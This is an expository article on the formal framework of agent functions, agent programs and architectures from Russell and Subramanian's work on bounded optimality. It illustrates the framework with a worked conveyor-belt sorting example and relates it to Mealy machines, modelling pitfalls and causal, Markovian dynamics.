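# Agent programs, architectures and agent functions: a formal framework for describing and comparing agents

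## Behaviour, program and machine: the three layers and the environment they face

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. *Agents and Environments*, part of Poole and Mackworth's 2023 textbook, lists a dog, a worm, a lamp and a corporation among its examples. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) count even a clock, as a degenerate case that perceives nothing and moves its hands regardless. They treat the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. We therefore learn little about something by calling it an agent, and a useful description must be exact enough to predict what it will do and to tell a better design from a worse one.

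In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian describe an agent in three layers. The agent function describes only the agent's behaviour. It specifies the action the agent takes after each sequence of inputs it could have received. The agent program is a finite piece of code that produces this behaviour. The architecture is the machine that runs the program, a fixed interpreter that advances it one time step at a time. The environment is outside all three layers. It supplies the inputs and changes in response to the actions.

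Russell and Norvig use the square-root key of a pocket calculator to show the difference between behaviour and program. The behaviour is a table that pairs each input with the number displayed, such as 1.1 with 1.048808848170152 and 1.2 with 1.095445115010332. The program doesn't store this table. It uses a few lines of code to run Newton's method, which starts from a guess of 1 and improves it until its square is very close to the input. For an input of 1.9, this takes five rounds. A program that kept halving an interval around the root would need about fifty to reach the same digits. The two programs behave identically if we compare only the final digits, but differ if we compare the display at every tick of the calculator's clock, because it stays blank for longer with interval-halving. If someone needs the digits by a certain tick, that delay can make the calculator useless. Russell and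 Subramanian define behaviour as what the agent does at each time step, which includes the steps when the display is blank.

### Where the layers come from

The agent function is the oldest of the three layers. Russell and Subramanian call it a fairly standard device and point to its use by Genesereth and Nilsson in 1987. The other layers go back to Russell and Wefald's *Do the right thing* (1991), where they argued that rationality is a property of programs within a finite architecture, and of their behaviour over time, rather than of individual decisions. Furcy (1999), who summarised the opening chapter, reports that Russell and Wefald already distinguished there between the mapping from percepts to actions, the program that implements it, and the architecture. According to Furcy, the distinction arose from a complaint about how agents were judged. Logicists judged an agent by whether its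 reasoning arrived at an action sequence that provably achieves its goals, and decision theorists by whether it arrived at one that maximises expected payoff. Both ignored the time the reasoning took, so a program could fully meet either standard without ever finishing.

Russell and Subramanian joined these pieces in one set of definitions. They put every quantity on a common time scale, gave the environment its own equations, and specified exactly how a program gives rise to an agent function. They said they did this because people can miss important distinctions when terms lack precise definitions. The treatment of slow programs is one example. According to Furcy's summary of the 1991 chapter, a program may implement the optimal mapping and still be useless because it takes forever to run. Under the 1995 definitions this cannot happen, because a program that is still computing when an action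 is due outputs a null action at that step. The null action is part of its agent function, which therefore differs from the optimal one.

Other researchers were developing similar models at the time. *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a chapter in an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, traces its model to two other works from 1995, one by Zhang and Mackworth on constraint nets and one by Rosenschein and Kaelbling. The terms used in that tradition correspond closely to those of the agent-function framework. The counterpart of the agent function is called a transduction, a controller implements it, and the agent consists of the controller and a body of sensors and actuators.

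### Why start with behaviour, and why not stop there

Russell and Subramanian initially define an agent by what it does, without requiring anything of its internal workings, even logical reasoning. They give three reasons. First, this treats planning and reasoning as means of finding the right thing to do, so a designer can ask what a given piece of reasoning contributes. Second, it allows for the view of researchers such as Brooks, or Agre and Chapman, that systems can do the right thing without planning or reasoning. Defining agency in terms of beliefs and inferences would have ruled out that view from the start. Third, it gives the designer more freedom in specifying subsystems, drawing the boundaries between them and connecting them, since the definition doesn't require any particular division into perception, memory and planning.

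One drawback of starting from the agent function is that it cannot distinguish between two agents that share the same function but work differently inside. Another is that the function is hard to determine by observation. Russell and Norvig say that one could in principle recover it by trying every percept sequence and recording the response, which would also require restarting the agent from scratch before each trial. But the resulting list is infinite unless one bounds the length of the sequences, and even for an agent that only plays chess they put the table at about 35^100 entries. In practice, people mostly know an agent function through a program that generates it.

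The framework adds a program layer because designers control an agent's actions by writing its program. A specification that demands the best possible action at every step may be useless, because choosing takes time and there may be no program that meets the demand. Russell and Subramanian therefore apply the requirement of optimality to the program. They call the best program that a given machine can run bounded-optimal. A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, has the best of all agent functions, whether or not any machine can produce it.

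### Percepts, actions and the agent function

Let T be the set of time steps, represented by the non-negative integers. Let O be the set of percepts, where a percept is what the agent receives from the environment at one time step, and let A be the set of actions open to the agent. A percept history assigns a percept O(t) to every time step t, and an action history assigns an action A(t) to every time step. Histories are infinite, but at any time an agent has received only a finite part of its percept history. The prefix O^t is the part up to and including time t, and it consists of the t + 1 percepts O(0), O(1), …, O(t).

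Definition 1 of the 1995 paper then reads as follows. An agent function is a mapping

f : percept prefixes → A, where A(t) = f(O^t).

The domain contains prefixes of every finite length, so a single f specifies the agent's actions over its whole life. The function f also assigns actions to prefixes that no environment of interest will produce. An assigned action may be the null action, which the program outputs at a step when it has not yet reached a decision.

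Because f receives only the prefix up to time t, the action at t can depend on past and present percepts but not on future ones. *Agents and Environments* uses the word "causal" for this property. The definition allows the percept that arrives at t to influence the action at t. This is an idealisation, but a reasonable one when the time steps are long compared with the agent's reaction time. With finer time steps, a real agent's action at t will depend only on percepts from before t.

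The function f does not take the agent's own past actions as input, whereas a transduction takes them along with the percepts. Omitting them loses no information if the agent is deterministic, because the first percept fixes the first action, the first two percepts fix the second, and so on. If the agent randomises, its past actions carry information that its percepts may lack.

### The environment

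Definition 2 describes the other side. An environment E consists of a set of states X, a distinguished initial state X₀, a transition function f_e and a perceptual filter f_p, which together satisfy three equations:

X(0) = X₀

X(t+1) = f_e(A(t), X(t))

O(t) = f_p(X(t))

The environment starts in its initial state. The function f_e then determines the state at t + 1 from the state and the action at t. What the agent perceives at t depends on the state at t and usually reveals only part of it. Because f_e takes only the state and the action as arguments, the state must include everything in the environment that affects what happens next. The agent's program is not an argument of f_e, so two agents that take the same action in the same state get the same next state, however they arrived at the action.

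An agent function f and an environment E together determine the whole history. The initial state X₀ gives the first percept O(0) through f_p, and f maps the prefix consisting of that one percept to the action A(0). Then f_e maps A(0) and X(0) to X(1), X(1) gives O(1), the two percepts so far give A(1), and so on. Russell and Subramanian write effects(f, E) for the resulting state history and [E, A^t] for the history that results from applying a fixed sequence of actions from the initial state, regardless of percepts. A fixed sequence produces the same actions in every environment, while the same f may act differently in each because the percepts differ.

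### Chance and continuous time

In this form the environment is deterministic and moves in discrete steps. Russell and Subramanian say that the definitions extend to non-deterministic and continuous environments, though the exposition becomes more complicated, and that none of their results depend significantly on either restriction. They leave the extension to the reader.

An extension to chance is not hard to sketch. In *Intelligent Agents* (a different chapter from Russell and Norvig's, with the same title), Wooldridge lets the transition function return a set of possible next states, so an agent and an environment generate a set of histories. A property that holds in all of them is an invariant of the pair. For example, if a reactor blows up in none of the histories that it and its controller could produce together, then not blowing up is an invariant property of the two. But the set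 doesn't assign probabilities to the histories, so we can't average over them. To allow averages, f_e has to return a probability distribution over next states, which makes effects(f, E) a distribution over histories.

We can also model chance without changing Definition 2 by drawing all the random outcomes beforehand and storing them in the initial state, where the agent cannot see them. A deterministic f_e then reads each outcome when it is needed. Each possible draw gives one deterministic environment, so the randomness is represented by a probability distribution p over a set 𝓔 of environments, which the 1995 paper already provides for.

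In continuous time, T becomes the non-negative real numbers, a prefix becomes everything perceived from time 0 up to t, and a differential equation replaces the rule for the next state, since there is no next moment. The loop above always yields exactly one history in discrete time, but it may yield none in continuous time. Consider a cart on a track, and an agent that drives it left at unit speed whenever it is on or to the right of a mark, and right at unit speed whenever it is to the left. If the cart starts on the mark, it has to move left, but as soon as it is left of the mark the agent drives it right, so no motion satisfies both rules. A real cart would jitter around the mark because its sensor and motor have delays. A modeller must either include the delay or exclude agent functions of this kind.

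### The modeller's choices

The definitions take O, A, X and the clock as given, but someone has to choose them. The same physical device can be described as quite different agents depending on that choice.

A camera's arrays of pixel intensities can serve as percepts, but according to *Agents and Environments*, percepts are more often higher-level features such as lines and edges, or something as specialised as the positions of bright orange dots. A program that receives pixels must spend time finding the dots, while one that receives their positions does not, because the sensor has already found them. A comparison between two such programs therefore means little. Percepts can also provide information about time. In some of the environments that Russell and Subramanian study, a special percept signals that the deadline has arrived. They describe an agent without this percept as "walking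 blindfolded towards the utility cliff", whereas an agent that has it can still meet the deadline by responding at once.

The modeller must also decide what to count as an action. Poole and Mackworth's textbook has a trading agent that keeps a household in toilet paper. The agent may order 12 rolls at $2.10 when the shop has run out or the price has changed. If A contains "buy 12 rolls", the model cannot represent this failure, because taking the action means that the purchase happened. If A contains "order 12 rolls", the failure belongs to f_e, where it can depend on the state of the shop. It is safer to include in A only commands, which the program fully determines, and to leave their consequences to the environment. A robot's own motors then count as part of its environment. If the robot commands itself to travel east at 1 metre per second but goes only approximately east at approximately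 that speed, f_e accounts for the discrepancy.

A step can last a hundredth of a second or a day. Steps can also vary in length, since a new one may begin whenever something of interest happens. Short steps produce long prefixes and many null actions, but long steps can do more damage because they hide delays, as an example below will show.

Finally, the choice of f_p determines which states the agent can tell apart. Wooldridge gives the example of a thermostat in a world with two facts, whether the room temperature is OK and whether John Major is Prime Minister. The thermostat senses only the temperature, so it has two percepts for four states and cannot tell a cold room under Major from a cold room under somebody else. States that yield the same percept form a group, and perception becomes less effective as these groups get larger. It ranges from a different percept for each state, which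 lets the agent distinguish every state, to a single percept for all states, which lets it distinguish none.

This concerns only a single moment, though. The agent function takes the whole prefix as input, and two states that produce the same percept now may have been preceded by different percepts. Even if every percept is the same, the agent function can tell the time from the length of the prefix. But no agent function can respond differently to two situations that have produced exactly the same percepts since time 0.

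### A sorting belt

Russell and Norvig point out that a real environment can be simpler than an artificial one. Their example is a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, where the lighting never varies, only parts of a certain kind come by, and the robot can only accept or reject them. Russell and Subramanian use an automated mail sorter, which must route each piece to a bin or reject it before the next one arrives; otherwise the machine jams. The following belt simplifies both examples enough to work through by hand.

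One item travels along the belt with a tag that reads 0 or 1. Items tagged 0 belong in the left bin and items tagged 1 in the right. Some of the 1s are smudged. A camera can see the tag only at t = 0. A pusher can move the item left or right at t = 0, 1 or 2. If it does not, the item runs off the end and counts as lost.

The actions are left, right and null. The percepts are 0 (a clean image of a 0), 1 (a clean image of a 1), s (a smudged image) and – (no tag in view). Each state records which of three kinds of tag the item has and where the item is, which can be position 0, 1 or 2 on the belt, the left bin, the right bin, or lost. There are therefore 18 states. The transition function f_e sends an item on the belt to the left bin if the action is left and to the right bin if it is right. If the action is null, the item moves to the next position, or becomes lost if it was at position 2.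 Once an item is in a bin or lost, no action changes the state. The filter f_p returns the image of the tag when the item is at position 0, and – otherwise.

The state has to include the position. Without it, a null action on an item still on the belt would sometimes lose the item and sometimes not, so f_e would not be a function.

The set 𝓔 has three environments. They share their states, their transition function and their filter, and differ only in the initial state:

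| Environment | Tag | Probability | Percept at t = 0 | Correct push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₀ | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | left |
| E₁ | clear 1 | 0.3 | 1 | right |
| Eₛ | smudged 1 | 0.1 | s | right |

The utility function is the designer's score for a whole state history. It is 1 if the item ends in the correct bin and 0 otherwise, regardless of which of the three steps the push occurs in. Russell and Subramanian call an environment together with a utility function a task environment.

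Take an agent function that outputs null at t = 0, then at t = 1 pushes left if the first percept was 0 and right if it was 1 or s, and outputs null on every other prefix. In Eₛ the loop runs like this:

| t | State X(t) | Percept O(t) | Action A(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | smudged 1, position 0 | s | null |
| 1 | smudged 1, position 1 | – | right |
| 2 | smudged 1, right bin | – | null |
| 3 | smudged 1, right bin | – | null |

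The state column is effects(f, Eₛ), and its utility is 1. All three environments give the percept – at t = 1, but the agent function can still choose the correct push because the prefix begins with s. An agent function treats s as just another symbol, so f can pair it with right. The machine determines whether a program can work out from the smudged image that the tag is a 1 before the item is gone.

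Many different agent functions have the same effects. Up to t = 2, the belt can produce only nine prefixes, three for each environment, out of the 84 possible with four percepts. With three actions available for each of the nine, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to assign actions to them. But in any one environment only seven state histories are possible, since the item goes left or right at one of three steps or is never pushed. Across the three environments, that gives 7³ = 343 distinguishable cases. The remaining differences are in what the agent does after the item has left the belt. Wooldridge calls two agents "behaviourally equivalent" with respect to an environment if they produce the same histories in it, but his histories record actions as well as states. By that stricter test, no two of the 19,683 assignments are equivalent in all three environments, since the nine prefixes occur whatever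 the agent does.

The belt also shows how a poor choice of time step can make a model inaccurate. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds, which gives the pusher 0.3 seconds to act, but a modeller uses a one-second step, perhaps because the plant's logs come once a second. A program that takes 0.8 seconds to read a tag now finishes within step 0, so in the model it pushes every item correctly and earns a utility of 1 each time. On the actual belt it misses every item, because each is gone half a second before the push. The symptom of this error is a modelled score that does not change when the machine slows down. For example, if a program that takes 0.2 seconds is moved to a processor of half the speed, it takes 0.4 seconds and goes from sorting every item on the real belt to losing every item, while its modelled score stays the same. The remedy is to shorten the step until any delay long enough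 to lose an item shows up in the agent function as null actions at t = 0, 1 and 2.

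## Specifying the architecture and the program

A null action on the sorting belt means that the machine was still working when the step ended. To predict when this happens, a modeller has to describe the machine and its code separately and state how the two combine. In Definition 3 of the 1995 paper, Russell and Subramanian write one step of the architecture M, running a program l, as a function:

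M : L_M × I × O → I × A

⟨I(t+1), A(t)⟩ = M(l, I(t), O(t))

M takes the program, the present internal state and the present percept, and returns the next internal state and the present action.

The set L_M contains every program that M can run. Russell and Subramanian call it a finite programming language, meaning that it contains finitely many programs. This is true of any machine with limited room for code. Their example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2^26 bits. It can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, of which far fewer play legal chess.

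The set I contains the possible internal states. An agent's internal state is everything it carries from one step to the next. The initial state, i₀, depends on the program. For example, of the calculator's two square-root programs, Newton's method starts with a single guess of 1 in memory, while interval-halving starts with the two ends of an interval.

M does not take the time, the environment state, or earlier percepts or actions as inputs, so these can affect A(t) only through I(t) or O(t). M and l are fixed for the agent's lifetime, so anything the agent learns must be stored in I, and the definition excludes machines that the environment can damage or rewrite.

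### What fits into one step

The equation does not limit how much work M does between receiving O(t) and returning A(t), but Russell and Subramanian point out that a physical machine executes only finitely many instructions in a time step. In practice the condition is stronger, because the same limit applies to every step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and every instruction takes at least a microsecond, M can run at most 100,000 instructions per step, however much the agent has stored by then.

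Work on the general theory of algorithms uses the stronger condition. *Basic interactive algorithms* (2025) credits Kolmogorov with the insight that an algorithm breaks down into steps "of a priori bounded complexity", and requires that a step explore only a bounded part of the state, which a fixed set of expressions picks out. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) has a similar requirement for algorithms that interact with their environment. For an agent, this suggests listing the places in memory that one step can consult, then checking that any two internal states that agree in all of those places lead to the same action and the same changes, given the same percept. *Reversify any sequential algorithm* (2021) adds that time is one of the bounded resources, so an algorithm can't hang forever within a step.

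M must therefore return an action on schedule, even if the program has not reached a decision. In that case, the action may be null or a repeat of the previous one, depending on the program's design. On the belt, null leaves the pusher where it is. Some agents have no null action. The delivery robot in *Hierarchical Control*, the next part of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, travels at constant speed and cannot stop, and its only command steers it left, right or straight. If its controller is late, the natural output is the previous steering command. M has to get that command from I, because A(t−1) is not one of its arguments.

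### Three programs for the belt

Let M run one instruction per step. It has a counter for the place in the program, which holds the number of the next instruction, and a register that starts empty and can hold either an image or a verdict. There are six instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| left | Push left |
| right | Push right |
| store | Copy the image in view, if there is one, into the register |
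| clean | Turn a stored smudged image into the image of a clean 1 |
| judge | Turn a stored clean 1 into verdict 1, and any other stored image into verdict 0 |
| push | Push left on verdict 0 and right on verdict 1; without a verdict, do nothing |

A program is a list of one to four instructions. M runs them in order and outputs null after the last one. L_M therefore has 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,554 members. An internal state is a pair (place, register). There are five places (1 to 4 and "end") and six possible register contents (empty, three images and two verdicts), so I has 30 members. Every belt program starts at i₀ = (1, empty).

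Three of the programs will be enough here:

- Guess left: left
- Rough reader: store, judge, push
- Careful reader: store, clean, judge, push

The rough reader mistakes a smudged 1 for a 0, because "judge" accepts only a clean 1 as a 1. The careful reader removes the smudge first. It gets every tag right, since only 1s have smudges on this belt.

Russell and Subramanian write kM for M sped up by a factor of k. 2M runs two instructions per step, but a push ends the step early so that no step outputs two actions. The tables below trace all three programs in Eₛ, the environment with the smudged 1. Each entry gives the internal state at the start of the step and the action at that step.

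On M:

| t | Percept | Guess left | Rough reader | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | (1, empty) → left | (1, empty) → null | (1, empty) → null |
| 1 | – | (end, empty) → null | (2, image s) → null | (2, image s) → null |
| 2 | – | (end, empty) → null | (3, verdict 0) → left | (3, image 1) → null |
| 3 | – | (end, empty) → null | (end, verdict 0) → null | (4, verdict 1) → right |

On 2M:

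| t | Percept | Guess left | Rough reader | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | (1, empty) → left | (1, empty) → null | (1, empty) → null |
| 1 | – | (end, empty) → null | (3, verdict 0) → left | (3, image 1) → right |
| 2 | – | (end, empty) → null | (end, verdict 0) → null | (end, verdict 1) → null |

On M, the careful reader gets the right answer but pushes at t = 3, after the item has run off the end. On 2M, it pushes at t = 1 and the item lands in the right bin. The rough reader pushes in time on both machines but sends this item the wrong way on both, because running the program faster doesn't change its output. The timing is the same for the other two tags, because the time each instruction takes doesn't depend on the image.

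### What the internal state has to hold

From t = 1 onwards, the percept is "–" regardless of the tag. When M runs the rough reader, it therefore receives the same program and percept at t = 2 in E₀ and E₁, but it must push left in E₀ and right in E₁. It can do this only because the internal state is (3, verdict 0) in E₀ and (3, verdict 1) in E₁. If the register were not part of I, M would receive identical arguments in both environments and, since it is a function, would have to push both items the same way.

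The careful reader shows why I must also include the place in the program. In E₁ the image is already clean, so the register holds image 1 at both t = 1 and t = 2. The percept is – at both steps. Yet M must run "clean" at t = 1 and "judge" at t = 2. Without the place, M would receive the same arguments both times and return the same result, so it would keep running "clean" and the item would be lost.

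*Exact Exploration* (2024) states that whenever the next state depends only on the present one, earlier history is unavailable unless the present state stores it. *Agents and Environments* calls what an agent has remembered its "belief state", and uses "belief" so broadly that a program counter counts as one.

An agent rarely needs to store everything. Russell and Norvig note that an agent program receives only a single percept each time it runs, and that storing the whole percept sequence is infeasible in complex domains. But storing less can change what the agent does. One rule for the household trading agent from the first section is to order 48 rolls whenever it has under 60 left and the price is more than 10% below its 20-day average. The controller can follow this rule exactly by keeping the last 20 prices. Poole and Mackworth also describe a controller that keeps only a running estimate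 of the average. This controller is easier to build, but its estimate gives recent prices more weight, so it may order on different days.

### Fixing the program gives a Mealy machine

Once we fix l, M becomes a map from I × O to I × A. This is a Mealy machine, an automaton whose output depends on both its state and its current input. George Mealy of Bell Labs described the model in *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* (1955) for designing circuits with memory. The *Mealy machine* entry in nLab, an online mathematics reference, gives it the same form as M, a single map from an input and a state to an output and a state.

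In the closely related Moore machine, the output depends only on the state. Every belt program on M fits this narrower model, because a step that pushes doesn't use the current percept. On 3M, the rough reader stores, judges and pushes, all at t = 0, so its first action depends on the percept it has just received. A Moore machine can't represent this dependence.

The rough reader on M can pass through eight internal states on the belt: the initial one, three with a stored image, two with a verdict, and two after the push. Some of the distinctions between these states don't affect its behaviour. According to a lemma in *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* (2013), one can merge two states of a Mealy machine exactly when they respond identically to all future inputs. At place 2, image 0 and image s meet this condition because "judge" turns both into verdict 0. The two states after the push also meet it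 because both output null forever. Merging both pairs leaves six states.

The merged machine behaves exactly like the rough reader on M, but it has no register and no list of instructions. A Mealy machine describes what the running agent does at each step, but not which part of this comes from the program and which from the architecture, so we can't use it to predict what the same program would do on 2M.

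### Where the program ends and the machine begins

Russell and Norvig sum up the relationship as "agent = architecture + program". The two contributions aren't separate, because the effect of changing the architecture depends on the program. Doubling the speed of M lets the careful reader sort an item it would otherwise lose, but makes no difference to guess left. In their account, the architecture may be a plain computer, or it may also include special hardware for camera images or a layer of software between the raw computer and the agent program.

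Poole and Mackworth instead divide an agent into a body and a controller, which receives percepts from the body and sends it commands. Two functions specify the controller, and both take the current belief state and percept as arguments. "Remember" returns the next belief state, and "command" returns the current command. Together they are M with l fixed, so the controller includes both the program and the machine that runs it.

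Applied to the belt, the three schemes divide the parts as follows:

| Part | Russell and Subramanian | Russell and Norvig | *Agents and Environments* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Environment (f_p) | Architecture | Body |
| Processor | Architecture M | Architecture | Controller |
| List of instructions | Program l | Program | Controller |
| Place and register | Internal state I | The program's memory | Belief state |
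| Pusher | Environment (f_e) | Architecture | Body |

The differences matter when something bypasses the program. Poole and Mackworth allow a body to act without its controller, as when somebody presses a robot's stop button. In Definition 3, every action is an output of M, so a stop button on the belt would have to be part of either f_e, where it would cancel the effect of any push action while someone holds it down, or M, where it would override l.

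The line between architecture and program can also be drawn in different places within a single agent. *Hierarchical Control* describes controllers in layers, where each layer treats the layers below it as a "virtual body". The delivery robot's top layer keeps a list of places to visit. It gives the coordinates of the next one to a middle layer, which steers towards it around obstacles and times out after 200 steps. The middle layer is the program to someone designing that layer, but part of the architecture to someone designing the top layer.

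### Code as data, and interpreters on interpreters

The line between program and internal state can move too. Take a machine U with just one program, u, whose internal states are pairs (l, i) of a belt program and an internal state of M. Define one step of U by

U(u, (l, i), o) = ⟨(l, i′), a⟩, where ⟨i′, a⟩ = M(l, i, o).

If U starts in the state (rough reader, (1, empty)), then at t = 0 it outputs the same action as M and stores the same next state, along with an unchanged copy of the code. At t = 1 it therefore starts from the same place and register contents as M, and the same holds at every later step, so U and M behave identically. The rough reader is now data, and u is a universal program that runs whatever code is in memory. But Definition 3 lets i₀ depend only on the program, so u by itself has only one initial state. To get three different belt agents, we have to count each combination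 of u and a stored list of instructions as a separate program.

U matches M's speed only because we defined one of its steps as one step of M. A real interpreter needs several instructions of its own for each instruction it runs. L_M has no loops, so an interpreter for belt programs requires a host machine H with a richer language. Suppose that the interpreter repeats two host instructions. "Fetch" copies the next belt instruction from the stored code, and "execute" carries it out and advances the place. The results then depend on how many host instructions H runs per step:

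| Host instructions per step | Guess left | Rough reader | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pushes at t = 1 | Never pushes | Never pushes |
| 2 (same as M) | Pushes at t = 0 | Pushes at t = 2 | Pushes at t = 3, too late |
| 4 (same as 2M) | Pushes at t = 0 | Pushes at t = 1 | Pushes at t = 1 |

A slow interpreter can make a program miss a percept altogether. With one host instruction per step, the readers never push, though one might expect them to push at half speed. "Fetch" takes up all of t = 0, and the tag is out of view when "execute" runs the "store" instruction at t = 1. The register therefore stays empty, and there is never a verdict to act on.

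With two host instructions per step, H and its interpreter behave exactly like M. We can describe such a controller either as M running the rough reader or as H running an interpreter with the rough reader in memory. Both descriptions are correct and predict the same pushes, but they differ in what the designer can choose. If the interpreter is part of the machine, the designer can choose only among the 1,554 belt programs, and the careful reader loses every item. If the designer may remove the interpreter and write for H directly, and H has the six belt instructions among its own, the careful reader finishes at t = 1. A sensible convention is to put in M whatever the designer has to accept, in l whatever the designer can choose, and in I whatever changes while the agent runs.

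### Specifications that are worthless

A model can satisfy Definition 3 and still make any task easy, for example by allowing unlimited work in a single step. A well-known case is the unit-cost random-access machine, an idealised computer in which each operation takes one unit of time, however long the numbers are. According to *How Fast Can We Multiply Large Integers on an Actual Computer?* (2014), this measure is excellent for many graph algorithms but becomes useless once multiplication is allowed. Squaring a number roughly doubles its length, so thirty squarings produce a number about a billion times as long as the first. By operating on such numbers, the machine can solve in polynomial time every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time. The usual remedy is to make the time counted for each operation proportional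 to the length of its numbers. Even then, a built-in multiplication instruction would make multiplying long integers trivial. The paper therefore suggests limiting the length of the registers and counting more time for multiplication than for other operations.

If a single instruction can do any amount of work, the agent model has no null actions where one would expect them, and speeding up the machine doesn't change its score. A time step that is too long produces the same symptoms, as the example with the one-second step showed. Shortening the step distinguishes the two faults, because null actions will appear if the step was too long, but an agent with unlimited instructions will still act at once.

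Another error is to allow unlimited internal state. Suppose that I contains all finite percept sequences and that M adds the latest percept at each step. If M can also look up an action for each sequence, the agent can implement any agent function. Russell and Norvig's table-driven agent works this way, appending every percept to a list and using the list to look up its action. *Functional Type Expressions of Sequential Circuits with the Notion of Referring Forms* (2024) reports that Mealy machines with an unlimited set of states can similarly represent every function whose output at each step depends only on the inputs so far.

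The error can be hard to spot. The trading agent's running average is a single number, but if it is a real number with unlimited digits, it can encode the entire price history. The error shows up when nobody can give the size of I in bits, or when that size grows the longer the agent runs. The belt's 30 internal states, by contrast, fit into 5 bits.

A modeller can also hide the decision procedure in M. Suppose we add a seventh instruction, "sort", that pushes any item in view into the correct bin. A program consisting of this one instruction is always right and finishes at t = 0, but only because whoever built M has already solved the sorting problem. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson discusses an extreme case, the claim that a waterfall plays chess under a suitable encoding of its inputs and outputs. If working out the encoding requires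 solving the chess problem, the waterfall contributes nothing and a program could ignore it. He therefore requires that the encoding be computable in a model of computation too weak to solve the problem by itself.

By this standard "sort" is clearly unacceptable, while "store" and "push" are fine because neither determines where an item belongs. The "clean" instruction is less clear-cut because it builds in the fact that only 1s have smudges. It is legitimate if the plant's processor has a circuit that carries it out in one step, but not if the modeller invented it to save the careful reader time.

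Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting machine does much of the work itself. Its programs are sequences of decision procedures, such as neural networks that read a zip code. The machine runs them in order, keeps the recommendation of the best one completed so far, and acts on it when it receives a signal that the next letter is arriving. As a result, the machine can't jam, whatever program it runs. Programs can still be compared fairly on this machine because they all benefit equally, but the absence of jams is due to the machine rather than to any of them. A simple test of how much M contributes is to replace the program with a trivial one. If the score hardly drops, most of the decision-making is in M.

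## Deriving the agent function from the program and the environment

The tables above follow three belt programs through a single environment, but an agent function has to give an action for every percept prefix, whichever environment produced it. In Definition 4, Russell and Subramanian get from one to the other by joining the machine's equation to the environment's. A program l running on M implements the agent function f = Agent(l, M), where for any environment E, f(O^t) = A(t) and

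O(t) = f_p(X(t))

⟨I(t+1), A(t)⟩ = M(l, I(t), O(t))

X(t+1) = f_e(A(t), X(t))

X(0) = X₀

I(0) = i₀

The last two equations set the starting point, and the other three apply again at every step. For the rough reader on 2M in E₁, the environment with the clear 1, step 0 goes like this:

1. The state gives the percept. The item is at position 0, so f_p returns 1.
2. The percept and the internal state give the action and the next internal state. 2M starts from (1, empty), runs "store" and "judge", and returns null together with (3, verdict 1).
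3. The action gives the next state. Since the action is null, f_e moves the item to position 1.

At t = 1 no tag is in view, so the percept is –. 2M runs "push" and returns right, and the item goes into the right bin. So far, f maps the prefix (1) to null and the prefix (1, –) to right.

### Why f is well defined

The equations contain the environment's state and its transition function, but f takes only percepts. Definition 4 therefore defines a function only if any two environments that produce the same percepts lead the program to the same actions. Induction over time steps shows that they do.

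Let E and E′ be two environments that produce the same percepts from step 0 to step t but may differ in every other way. At step 0 the internal state is i₀ in both. Suppose the internal state is also the same in both at some step k ≤ t. The percept at k is the same by assumption, and both environments have the same M and l. Since M is a function, it returns the same action and the same next internal state in both. By induction, this holds at every step up to t, so A(t) is the same in E and E′.

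Substitution makes the same point. Write M_I and M_A for the two outputs of M, the next internal state and the action. Then

A(0) = M_A(l, i₀, O(0))

A(1) = M_A(l, M_I(l, i₀, O(0)), O(1))

and so on, with one more layer at each step. Once we have fixed the machine and the program, the percepts are the only variables left. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, unroll an agent's memory in this way and call the result a "history compression function". Theirs takes past actions as well as percepts, which makes no difference for a deterministic agent.

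We also need f to have a value for every prefix. For any finite list of percepts, we can build an environment that produces it. Its state is a position on a tape with the percepts printed in order, f_e advances the tape one position whatever the agent does, and f_p reads the percept at that position. The definition needs the words "for any environment" because the belt never shows a second tag, so the belt environments alone would not give f a value for the prefix (1, 0). A tape can produce that prefix, and the rough reader on 2M then pushes right at t = 1, because it has already read the 1 and doesn't look again.

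### What "Markovian" means here

Russell and Subramanian call this construction "Markovian" and say it ensures that actions can only be based on the past, not the future, because M computes A(t) from O(t) and I(t), and I(t) comes only from percepts before t. In *The differential calculus of causal functions*, Sprunger and Jacobs (2019) define a function from input sequences to output sequences as causal if, whenever two input sequences agree up to step k, their outputs do too. They also match each causal function with exactly one family of maps, in which the map for step k takes the first k + 1 inputs to a single output. An agent function is such a family. The Markovian construction therefore excludes only dependence on the future, and any further restriction has to come from the limits of a particular machine.

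Without this exclusion, the loop might have no solution. Suppose a lamp is lit at t + 1 exactly when the agent presses a button at t, and the agent is supposed to press exactly when the lamp will be dark at t + 1. Then no history satisfies both rules. If the agent presses, the lamp will be lit, so the agent should not have pressed. If it doesn't press, the lamp will be dark, so it should have pressed.

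A process is Markov if its next state depends only on its present one. In Definition 4, the pair (X(t), I(t)) has this property. The pair determines the percept, the percept and the internal state determine the action and I(t+1), and the action and the environment state determine X(t+1). Neither X(t) nor I(t) is enough by itself. For example, an item at position 1 may be in a bin or still on the belt at the next step, depending on the agent's internal state. The pair is also Markov when chance plays a part. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014) combines a finite-memory agent with a partly hidden environment and obtains a Markov chain whose states are pairs of an environment state and a memory state.

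None of this requires the percepts to reveal the state or to form a Markov process themselves. On the belt, the percept at t = 1 is – for all three tags. Suppose we add a second camera at position 2, and the agent doesn't push. After the – at t = 1, the probability that the next percept is 0 is 0.6 if we know only the present percept, but 1 if we also know that the first percept was 0. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) makes the general point that in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem whose state is Markov but only partly visible, the Markov property "no longer holds for observations".

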